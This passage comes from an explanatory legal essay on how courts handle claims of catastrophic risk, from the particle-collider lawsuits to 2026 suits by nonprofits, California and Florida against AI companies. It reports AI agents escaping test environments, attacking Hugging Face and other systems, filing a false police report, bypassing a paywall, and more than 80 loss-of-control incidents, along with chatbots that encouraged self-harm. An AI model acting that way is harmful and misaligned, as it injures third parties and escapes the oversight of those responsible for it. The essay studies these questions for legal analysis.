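In a 2008 article for a technology law review at the University of Michigan, Tan describes the government's reply. The government argued that CERN was not a federal agency and that the deadline for a challenge had passed, since the agencies had committed themselves to the project in 1997 or 1998. It also argued that Sancho had no "credible injury" personal to him, because the collider would have to destroy the whole world to affect him. The argument that the injury was not personal sounds absurd, since someone who dies with everyone else has still died, but the argument that it was not credible was stronger.

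Judge Helen Gillmor rejected the claim under the precautionary principle at a hearing on September 2, because the United States had never adopted that principle as law. On September 26 she dismissed the rest. The United States had contributed $531 million of an estimated $8 billion, less than 7%, and was only a non-voting observer at CERN. She found that this did not amount to a major federal action, so she had no jurisdiction. She did not rule on standing or address whether black holes were likely. She acknowledged a "disagreement among scientists" but thought it belonged in the political process. The collider had started up on September 10 and broken down nine days later, so the court ruled before any high-energy collisions took place.

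Wagner appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In August 2010, almost five months after the collider began colliding protons at record energies, the court upheld the dismissal in a short opinion, but for a different reason. The judges held that Wagner lacked standing because he had alleged only that the experiments might have adverse consequences, and a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. They added that he would have failed the rest of the standing test anyway. CERN had built the collider and the US government had no control over it, so the lack of an American study could not cause the catastrophe he feared, and ordering one would not prevent it.

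Gillmor's reason applied to a foreign machine with a little American funding, so an AI company in San Francisco could not use it. The Ninth Circuit's reason could stop almost anyone who asks a federal judge to prevent an unprecedented disaster. A European challenge got only slightly further. A group led by the German chemist Otto Rössler went to the European Court of Human Rights, which immediately refused an emergency order but, Tan reports, let the rest of the complaint go forward as a possible violation of the right to life.

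### A risk that judges could count

In 2006 a much smaller danger was enough for a court to hear an environmental group's case. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) had challenged an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule that let farmers keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that thins the ozone layer. The group's expert estimated that the extra pesticide would eventually cause more than ten deaths and more than 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers in the United States.

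Judges on the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached opposite results on the same rule by counting different harms over different periods. They first ruled that NRDC had no standing. They spread ten deaths over 145 years and a population of about 293 million, which comes to 1 in 4.2 billion per person per year, and called the risk trivial. NRDC asked them to reconsider, and five months later they withdrew that opinion. This time they looked at a person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer, which was between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them could expect to develop cancer because of the rule, and the judges held that this was enough for standing.

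The reasoning works because cancer risks add up across people, just as a yearly risk adds up over time. If half a million members each face a risk of 1 in 200,000, the chance that at least one of them gets cancer is 92%. If each faces a risk of 1 in 129,000, the chance is 98%. NRDC could therefore say that the rule would almost certainly injure at least one of its members, even though nobody could identify that member in advance.

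The risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone or no one doesn't add up across plaintiffs in this way. The group with links to CERN had put the risk from the Brookhaven collider below one in 50 million over ten years. If the risk were exactly one in 50 million, the chance that the collider would kill at least one member of an organization would be the same whether the organization had one member or half a million. Recruiting more plaintiffs therefore doesn't strengthen a case about extinction the way it strengthens a case about cancer.

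A judge can do very little with even an enormous risk if nobody knows how to calculate it. Someone who could prove that AI had a 10% chance of killing her would face a danger 20,000 times greater than the one that got NRDC into court. But NRDC could calculate its risk from models of the ozone layer and skin cancer, and the competing figures differed by a factor of less than two. The safety researchers whom Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed gave estimates from 0.1% to 100%.

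Even when plaintiffs can quantify a risk, courts will hear their case only in narrow circumstances. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a challenge to a tire safety rule by Public Citizen, a consumer group, because plaintiffs must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial chance of harm once the increase is included. A year later, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, the Supreme Court ruled that it was not enough that a Forest Service policy would probably affect some of the Sierra Club's 700,000 members, and required a named person. NRDC might still pass, since the thinner ozone layer exposed all of its members. But it eventually lost its case because the judges held that the treaty decisions it relied on were not law that an American court could enforce.

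### A chain of possibilities

*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) is the case defendants are most likely to cite against a plaintiff who fears an AI takeover. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that gave the US government more power to monitor foreigners abroad, because they regularly talked to people the government would want to monitor. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they lacked standing because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending".

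Justice Samuel Alito listed what would have to happen before the law harmed the plaintiffs. The government would have to target their contacts, choose this law over its other powers, persuade a special surveillance court to approve, succeed in intercepting something, and catch a conversation that included the plaintiffs. He called this a "highly attenuated chain of possibilities". Some of the plaintiffs had paid to travel abroad to talk to their contacts in person. Alito answered that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending.

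The scenarios that experts use to explain how AI might escape control are also chains of possible events. A 33% chance of disaster isn't "certainly impending", though most people would call it an emergency. A footnote in *Clapper* mentions cases in which a "substantial risk" was enough, and the Supreme Court repeated that alternative a year later, so a plaintiff with good evidence of a 33% risk would at least have an argument. The Hugging Face attack would help, because it shows that the first steps, in which agents escape from a test and cooperate to break into other systems, have already happened. But the remaining steps depend on what AI systems, companies and governments choose to do, and *Clapper* shows that judges are reluctant to guess at the choices of people who are not before the court.

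### Private plaintiffs in a state court

The constitutional test binds only federal courts. *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* pointed out that Gillmor's ruling left open whether an American state court could have heard the collider case. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, and asked for an order barring the companies from developing or deploying new models.

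They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show a loss of money or property to sue under this law. The nonprofits say that AI's dangers have forced them to divert resources from other planned work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar claim in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy. In federal court, *Clapper* and a 2024 decision about the abortion pill would make the same claim much weaker.

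The groups base their right to sue on some hours of staff time, which they can count, but their argument in court is that the defendants might kill everyone. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) supports that argument mainly with the companies' own words. It quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

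Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Altman's remark sounds like a joke, and Amodei's estimate specifies neither an event nor a period, though the plaintiffs present such figures as odds of extreme devastation. Anthropic's November 10 filing with securities regulators is stronger evidence. It warned investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. This warning is hard to dismiss as advertising, because a company can be liable for misleading its investors. But companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, because a warning protects them if something goes wrong.

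The plaintiffs also point to harm that has already happened. AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. All four incidents involve OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are weak evidence for an order against Google, Meta and SpaceX. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the plaintiffs argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance through past incidents and potential future harm. Even if the judge agrees that they may sue, the order they want goes far beyond the loss that entitles them to sue.

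### Breaking the law to prevent a disaster

A criminal defendant doesn't need standing, because the state has brought her to court. If her defense is that she had to break the law to prevent something worse, the danger becomes part of the case. Anyone willing to risk a conviction can therefore try to get a court to consider the dangers of AI.

On Saturday, February 22, 2025, members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent international ban on AI development, chained the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters shut and sat down in front of it. The police told them that they were on private property and could go on protesting on the public sidewalk a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. They refused to move, and someone had to cut the chain. Prosecutors charged one of them, a retired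 teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, with four misdemeanors. Before the trial, Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity.

Under California's standard jury instruction, a defendant who pleads necessity must prove that six things are more likely true than not:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
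2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
4. She actually believed that her acts were necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would also have believed this in the circumstances.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

A hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard meets all six requirements. Kaufmyn met the last one, since she hadn't built the technology. Her belief was also plainly sincere, because she said before the trial that she was willing to accept the consequences. The third requirement probably favored her too, although a chained door can trap people in a fire and the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the protest had endangered the public.

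The other three were much harder. An emergency normally means an imminent danger, and in February 2025 even very worried experts were talking about a danger years away. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who signed the superintelligence statement, testified for the defense. He could explain why the danger was serious, but a danger with no date doesn't easily count as an emergency.

Kaufmyn also had legal alternatives, such as protesting on the sidewalk. She could answer that years of lawful protest had achieved nothing, but judges usually consider a legal option available even if it hasn't persuaded anyone yet. The Ninth Circuit took this view in *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a case about protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Tucson over American policy in El Salvador. It held that a legal alternative always exists because Congress can always change a policy, and it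 barred the necessity defense for protesters who break a law other than the one they object to. That rule binds federal judges in California but not state judges like the one who tried Kaufmyn.

The blockade was also unlikely to prevent anything, so it is hard to argue that believing it necessary was reasonable. Breaking into the cabin keeps the hiker warm, but locking one door on a Saturday does not slow the development of superintelligence, except perhaps by attracting publicity, which lawful protest also does.

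A judge can keep the necessity defense from the jury if the defendant has no evidence for one of its requirements. Judge Michael Begert probably let Kaufmyn's jury consider it. In NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who supports her, says that the jury "rejected" the defense, and International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports the same. Russell's appearance also suggests this, because a judge who had excluded the defense would have had little reason to admit an expert on AI risk. This evidence is indirect, because neither account quotes the jury instructions, and people sometimes say that a jury rejected an argument when it only heard the argument and convicted. Kaufmyn's defense team had also subpoenaed Altman to testify about the danger, but the court canceled the subpoena in December 2025.

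The jury found Kaufmyn guilty in June 2026. Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The district attorney's office counts four convictions, including one for interfering with a business, but Mishaan said the judge had dismissed that charge because it raised free speech problems under the First Amendment.

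The jurors reached their verdict a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had admitted that its agents were responsible for the attack by the time Kaufmyn reported to jail on August 14. The jurors might have been more sympathetic after the attack, but it would not have helped her much legally, because the necessity defense depends on the emergency she faced when she sat down in front of the door.

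Climate protesters have occasionally done better. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had damaged a chimney at the Kingsnorth power station, after the climate scientist James Hansen testified that its emissions were harming property elsewhere. In 2019 an appeals court in Washington State overturned the conviction of Ken Ward, who had shut a valve on an oil pipeline, because the trial judge had not let him argue necessity. The defendants in both cases could say that the damage had already begun. An AI protester could now say that about cyberattacks, but Stop AI wants to prevent extinction.

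Kaufmyn has since turned to the city's elected supervisors because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". Prosecutors could cite that remark as evidence that a legal alternative existed.

### California and the meaning of a nuisance

A state can have a case heard without claiming that it has been injured or that disaster is imminent. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that this was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

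A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that a community shares, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. California law requires the nuisance to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and lets public officials ask a court to end it. Officials can act before everyone at risk has been harmed. In a case that ran for almost two decades, ten California cities and counties made three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older houses, including houses where no child had yet been poisoned. The companies eventually settled for $305 million. The paint was already on the walls, so a judge could order someone to remove it, but the danger from the next AI model is harder to locate.

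Bonta deals with this by suing mainly over how OpenAI tests its models. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants the court to weigh the potential harm to businesses, institutions and internet users against the social value of unsafe testing. This is shrewd because the social value of careless testing is hard to defend, whereas the social value of AI itself is large and hard to measure, and Bonta himself praises its potential for science and medicine.

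### From rogue machines to foreseeable accidents

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", although accounts of it have "evoked science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. He alleges that OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, put them in a test environment with flaws they could exploit, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out.

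How the incident is described could affect who is held responsible. If a machine with a will of its own did something nobody could predict, OpenAI might seem as much a victim as Hugging Face. If a company left a dangerous thing badly guarded, a judge can draw on centuries of similar cases. Bonta's account is close to that of Eric Brandwine, the Amazon engineer who blamed the controls around the models. But Bonta also needs to show that the models are dangerous, and he alleges that they behave unpredictably and can be deceptive and destructive. That is compatible with blaming the controls, since the owner of a vicious dog can foresee a bite without knowing when it will come.

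OpenAI's own warnings help him here. The company has talked about the risk of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and in this lawsuit those statements are evidence that it knew of the risk. A judge may find an executive's warning useful because it comes from the defendant, even though a conservative in an Engagious focus group could dismiss the same warning as self-serving.

A second part of the case concerns what OpenAI told the public. Bonta alleges that the company promised close monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own policies. If a judge finds that these assurances were likely to deceive people, the state can win on that claim without proving anything about the probability of a disaster. Documents and witnesses can contradict a company's claim to have a danger under control because the claim is about the present, whereas an expert who warns of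 catastrophe has to defend a forecast.

OpenAI told California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The count is OpenAI's own, and not all of the incidents were cyberattacks. Even so, they give the state something close to the record of small failures that engineers use to estimate the risk of large ones. They are much stronger evidence of how often agents escape in one company's tests than of whether an escape could kill anyone.

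Bonta still cites the risk of catastrophe to argue for urgency, quoting a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". But he doesn't ask the court to find that the warning is true. He summarized the law as "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place", a rule that a judge could also apply to ordinary machinery such as a crane.

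### What California wants, and OpenAI's reply

Bonta asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations, end the nuisance, return money it obtained improperly, and give up profits from the violations. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, so if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI.

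The deception claim could cost far more, because a court may count violations by the number of misleading messages or the people who received them. California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at only $1,250 a violation, because the courts counted some 240,000 violations. For anyone worried about catastrophe, though, the orders matter more than the money, because an order about test environments would apply to OpenAI's next model, and the company could not withdraw from it as it could from a voluntary pledge.

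California's suit against OpenAI, unlike the nonprofits' suit, doesn't ask the court to stop AI development. The state has a lot to lose if development stops. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* reports that California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the boom helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. The budget may be part of the reason for the modest request, but a careful lawyer would also ask for no more, since a judge is more likely to order a company to secure its tests than to close an industry.

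OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behavior. His objection to being singled out is fair as policy, because an order against one company does not bind its competitors, but it could backfire in court by suggesting that the problem was foreseeable.

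The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the investigation that led to the suit. Pusateri says the company engaged constructively. Bonta says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If the case survives OpenAI's first attempts to have it dismissed, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath. That may be the most useful result for people outside the companies, who have had to rely on what the companies choose to publish. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

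### Florida's two lawsuits in one

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on June 1, 2026, six weeks before the Hugging Face attack, over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and got children addicted, while OpenAI advertised it as safe. Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and the state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

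The feared catastrophe entered the case later, on September 28, when Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the judge for a temporary order prohibiting OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards and approval from independent third parties. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that he cited the agents' attacks on other companies' servers and government websites. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI and Altman had asked the government to "tie them to the mast" by claiming they could not stop their "potentially civilization-ending endeavors" unless it forced them to. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

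Uthmeier's request goes further than Bonta's, and it fits his original lawsuit less well. A temporary order is supposed to protect the plaintiff from the harm the lawsuit is about, and a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide is a different problem from an agent that escapes during a test. Eight other states are also seeking limits that go beyond the harms they allege. They sued OpenAI in October over chatbots that allegedly coached users to harm themselves or others, and they want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values, the Hindustan Times reports. As of mid-November, the Florida judge had not ruled on Uthmeier's motion.

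## What a judge accepts as evidence of catastrophic risk

A plaintiff who is allowed to sue over a feared catastrophe still has to prove that the danger is real. Since the disaster hasn't happened, most of the proof has to come from experts. In a US federal court, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. Sometimes the judge also has to decide, months before any trial, whether to stop the activity until then.

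### Two filters for expert testimony

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence mainly tests whether expert testimony is reliable. An expert may give an opinion if she is qualified, the opinion would help the jury, and it rests on enough facts and on reliable methods that she has applied properly. The side that calls her must show that each of these conditions is more likely met than not.

The Supreme Court explained how to judge the reliability of expert testimony in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Judges should consider whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method goes wrong, and whether the field generally accepts it. These factors are a guide, so a judge can admit an expert's opinion that does badly on some of them.

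Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. For example, a judge can keep an accurate photograph of a murder victim from the jury if nobody disputes how the victim died. Evidence that has no bearing on the dispute is irrelevant, and the judge excludes it without this weighing.

An estimate of the chance of human extinction could be excluded under either rule. Nobody can test it, and because of probability neglect, it may frighten jurors about as much at 1% as at 30%. State courts have their own versions of these rules. California's judges, who will hear the state's suit against OpenAI, must also exclude speculative expert opinions.

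### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in 2024, alleging that they had broken a promise to keep the company a nonprofit. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. It was about a charity, but Musk's lawyers wanted jurors to understand why the promise had mattered, so they hired Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who also testified for the Stop AI protester Wynd Kaufmyn.

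Russell offered four opinions: that AI is a powerful and transformative technology, that it carries substantial risks unless people learn to understand and control it, that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks) despite those risks, and that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them. OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude all four. In its motion, OpenAI called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, which pointed out that Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 extinction statement.

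The contradiction embarrassed OpenAI but did little to help Russell, because Rule 702 concerns the expert's methods, not the other side's past statements. Altman's own warnings may be admissible, however. The rule against hearsay keeps out most statements made outside court, but it does not cover a party's own statements when an opponent uses them against that party. A plaintiff may therefore find it easier to show a jury a chief executive's past statements about extinction than a survey of experts.

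At a hearing on March 13, OpenAI's lawyer focused on an estimate he attributed to Russell, that the risk of an existential catastrophe was 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, a cumulative risk of 10 to 26 percent. Local News Matters reports that he called the figure unscientific, an objection under Rule 702, and said it might make jurors worry about themselves and their families, an objection under Rule 403. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell had not quantified the risk and had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that a risk existed.

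Because of that reply, Russell didn't have to defend the number, but Musk lost the opinion. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued on March 25 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that an expert can't be a "conduit" for other people's statements. Experts may rely on what others have said if specialists in their field normally would, but they have to add some analysis of their own. She also found under Rule 403 that, to the extent the fourth opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value. She excluded that opinion and admitted the other three.

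The judge's reasons covered only the numbers, but she excluded the whole opinion, so it was unclear whether Russell could still call the risk catastrophic without giving a probability. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, raised the matter again on April 30, before the jury came in. "We all could die because of AI," he told her, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She answered that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible", which did not include extinction.

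Gonzalez Rogers gave different reasons on the two occasions. In March she rejected OpenAI's argument that Russell's opinions were irrelevant. Although Russell had not examined OpenAI's own safety practices, she thought AI's power and dangers bore directly on Musk's claim that the company had put profit first. In April she spoke mostly about relevance. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) quotes her telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." According to NTD, she added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

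The judge rejected borrowed numbers as unsupported, and she kept out the wider debate because the jury had to decide a dispute about a charity. It would be wrong to cite the case as a finding that extinction risk is junk science. In a lawsuit about the dangers of AI, relevance would mostly stop being a problem, but the numbers would still be open to the same objection, although another judge would not have to follow her ruling.

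### What the jury heard

Russell testified on May 4 for $5,000 an hour. He told jurors about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and chatbots that draw some users into psychosis, ABC News reports. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* also lists cyberattacks and misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. He also said that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage, and that this winner-take-all struggle itself threatened humanity.

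The jury heard about extinction anyway, when Musk testified that he had helped found OpenAI partly because AI "could also kill everyone". A witness can describe his own motives without satisfying Rule 702, since the testimony is evidence of what he feared, not of whether he was right. As a result, the bluntest warning came from a man with a competing AI company, and the jury never heard a scientist questioned about the evidence for it.

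On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for filing his suit. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed Musk's claims, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

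### Why another rough estimate got in

Gonzalez Rogers admitted an estimate that was at least as debatable as Russell's. The financial economist C. Paul Wazzan calculated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value, and his method put Musk's claim as high as $134 billion. OpenAI objected that he had used no accepted methodology and had chosen convenient factors. Gonzalez Rogers found him "not particularly persuasive" at the March hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*, but let him testify.

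Unlike Russell, Wazzan had made his own estimate. He based it on Musk's share of OpenAI's early funding, the stake the founders had proposed for him in 2017, his stake in his later AI company, and his nonfinancial help, and he explained how each factor affected the result. The judge wrote that the circumstances were new enough to excuse the lack of a standard method, and that the complaint that he had picked convenient factors affected how much weight the testimony deserved, not whether the jury could hear it.

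This suggests that an expert who wants a probability of catastrophe admitted would have to present it as her own, say what event and period it covers, and explain how she reached it. For AI, she could start from data such as OpenAI's count of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents, which would support an ordinary estimate of how often agents escape. The step from an escape to millions of deaths would still depend on judgment, and she might fail there. She also could not rely on experience, as Wazzan could with investing in start-ups, because no one has experience of extinctions. A judge could still exclude a carefully derived estimate under Rule 403.

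The same order limits the use of public warnings. Musk wanted to introduce a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about why he had left the company, and Gonzalez Rogers excluded them as hearsay. She allowed testimony from two former OpenAI board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, about an article in *The Economist* because they had written it, but excluded McCauley's answers about a newspaper article by someone else. A plaintiff who wanted to use Jacob Coxon's resignation post to prove that Anthropic is dangerous would probably have to call Coxon as a witness.

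### Stopping something before the trial

A preliminary injunction orders someone to stop an activity until the court has tried the case, which can take years. A judge may have to decide on one within days. In 1986 Judge Richard Posner, of the federal appeals court in Chicago, reduced the decision to a formula. A judge should issue the order if

P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant),

where P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial. H(plaintiff) is the harm the plaintiff will suffer if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and H(defendant) is the harm the defendant will suffer if the judge wrongly grants it. Suppose a preservation group has a 40% chance of winning a suit to save a building. Losing the building would cost the group $3 million, and waiting for the trial would cost the owner $1 million. The left side is $1.2 million and the right side is $600,000, so the judge should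 stop the demolition even though the group will probably lose.

The formula works badly when the possible harm is human extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each, close to the value that US regulators use, come to $80 quadrillion. A one in a million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $80 billion, ten times the estimated $8 billion cost of the Large Hadron Collider. The expected loss would exceed the collider's cost at any chance of disaster above about one in ten million. Hardly anyone could prove that a risk was that small, because a safety argument is quite likely to contain an error.

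That calculation simplifies by using the chance of disaster as P. P is the chance that the plaintiff wins, and the chance of disaster is part of H(plaintiff). If the disaster has a one in a million chance of happening before the trial, H(plaintiff) is $80 billion, and the judge should stop the $8 billion project only if the plaintiff has more than about a 9% chance of winning.

The probability that a technology causes a catastrophe can be unrelated to the probability that a lawsuit against it succeeds. In the collider lawsuit in Hawaii, the main legal question was whether American agencies owed the public an environmental study, and the answer did not depend on the risk from black holes. In a public nuisance case the two probabilities are linked, because a more dangerous activity is more likely to count as a nuisance.

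Even the corrected formula gives strange results. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, a lawsuit with a 1 in 5,000 chance of winning would be enough to stop the project. The defendant could also claim that lives depend on the project. Stephen Hawking called the collider "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out", and an AI company could say that its next model might prevent a pandemic. When the numbers are enormous on both sides, the result depends on which tiny probability the judge believes.

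Most courts avoid this by setting minimum requirements. Since *Winter v. NRDC*, a 2008 Supreme Court case about whales and Navy sonar, a plaintiff must show that she is likely to win and that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible, without the order. Gonzalez Rogers applied this kind of test when Musk asked her in 2025 to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. She called his claim of irreparable harm a "stretch" (Ortutay and O'Brien 2025), then refused the order because it was a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed at all (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). Under Posner's formula, a 50% chance would have been enough if Musk had more to lose than OpenAI.

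These requirements protect defendants from far-fetched lawsuits. But read literally, *Winter* would also bar a preliminary injunction against an activity with a well-proven 10% chance of killing everyone before the trial, because 10% is not "likely". A judge could avoid that result by treating exposure to such a risk as a harm in itself.

### The price of everyone

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson tried to work out how a judge should decide a request to stop the collider if a plaintiff ever established standing. He found that cost-benefit analysis depends on a price for human extinction that no one can justify. The table gives several prices he discusses and, for each, the chance of disaster at which the expected loss would equal the cost of an $8 billion project.

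| Loss if everyone dies | Basis | Chance of disaster that equals $8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Common law awards no damages for death itself | None |
| $600 trillion | $50,000 a life, doubled to allow for future people | 1 in 75,000 |
| $30 quadrillion | $5 million a life for 6 billion people | 1 in 3.75 million |
| $3.87 septillion | $129,000 for each year of life until the Sun destroys the Earth | 1 in 480 trillion |
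| Infinite | No benefit could justify the loss | Any chance above zero |

The $600 trillion figure is Posner's own. In a book on catastrophes, he estimated that the Brookhaven collider would produce a net loss of $100 million once he included the risk of extinction. Johnson changed two of Posner's guesses, raising the value of the research from $250 million to $350 million a year and lowering the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. These changes turned the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion.

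Posner set a low price on a life because he thought people demand disproportionately little to accept a tiny risk. Johnson objects that a death matters just as much when its cause was unlikely. Research on seat belts suggests Posner is probably right about how people behave, but their first reaction to a tiny risk is a poor basis for a calculation about everyone's survival.

### Experts who all have a stake

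A judge who can't rely on the formula has to rely on experts, and Johnson argues that none of the experts on the collider were neutral because they were either "afraid for their livelihoods or afraid for their lives". About half the world's particle physicists came to CERN for their research. All five members of the group that assessed the collider's safety in 2008 worked in CERN's theory division. The group relied on a paper that one of its members, Michelangelo Mangano, wrote with Steven Giddings. Giddings already had approval for a visiting position at CERN. Johnson remarks that it would be a scandal if a drug company had tested a medicine this way.

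The *Daubert* factors don't help much here. The best test of whether the collider could destroy the Earth was to turn it on. General acceptance heavily favored CERN, but the scientists whose acceptance counted were the ones who wanted the machine. Peer review also favored CERN, since a physics journal had published the Giddings and Mangano paper and the usual journals had rejected work by one of the main critics. Johnson answers that both critics had posted their papers online, where physicists discussed them at length. This is his weakest argument, because physicists can discuss a paper at length and still reject it.

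AI is a somewhat easier subject for a court. Researchers can test, without endangering the world, whether a model deceives people or breaks out of a test environment, and many of them work outside the AI companies. But they aren't neutral either. Russell has campaigned for restrictions on AI and helped found an international association for safe AI. Gonzalez Rogers cited that work among Russell's qualifications, while OpenAI saw him as a doomer. Judges usually let the other side question an expert about bias and leave the jury to decide how much it matters.

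### Judging the assessment instead of the science

Johnson's solution is for judges to examine how the scientists reached their conclusion that an experiment is safe. A judge can't check the physics, but judges have long experience of deciding whether people were careful, honest and independent. He proposed four questions in 2009:

- **Is the theory solid?** A judge should trust a new or fast-changing theory less. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make black holes. Two years later, theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. CERN then said the black holes would evaporate, and when a leading physicist questioned that, it commissioned an argument that did not depend on evaporation.
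- **Is the work likely to contain mistakes?** Long chains of reasoning and untested assumptions add to the risk of error. CERN's final argument relied partly on observations of eight white dwarf stars, and for five of them it cited a single paper.
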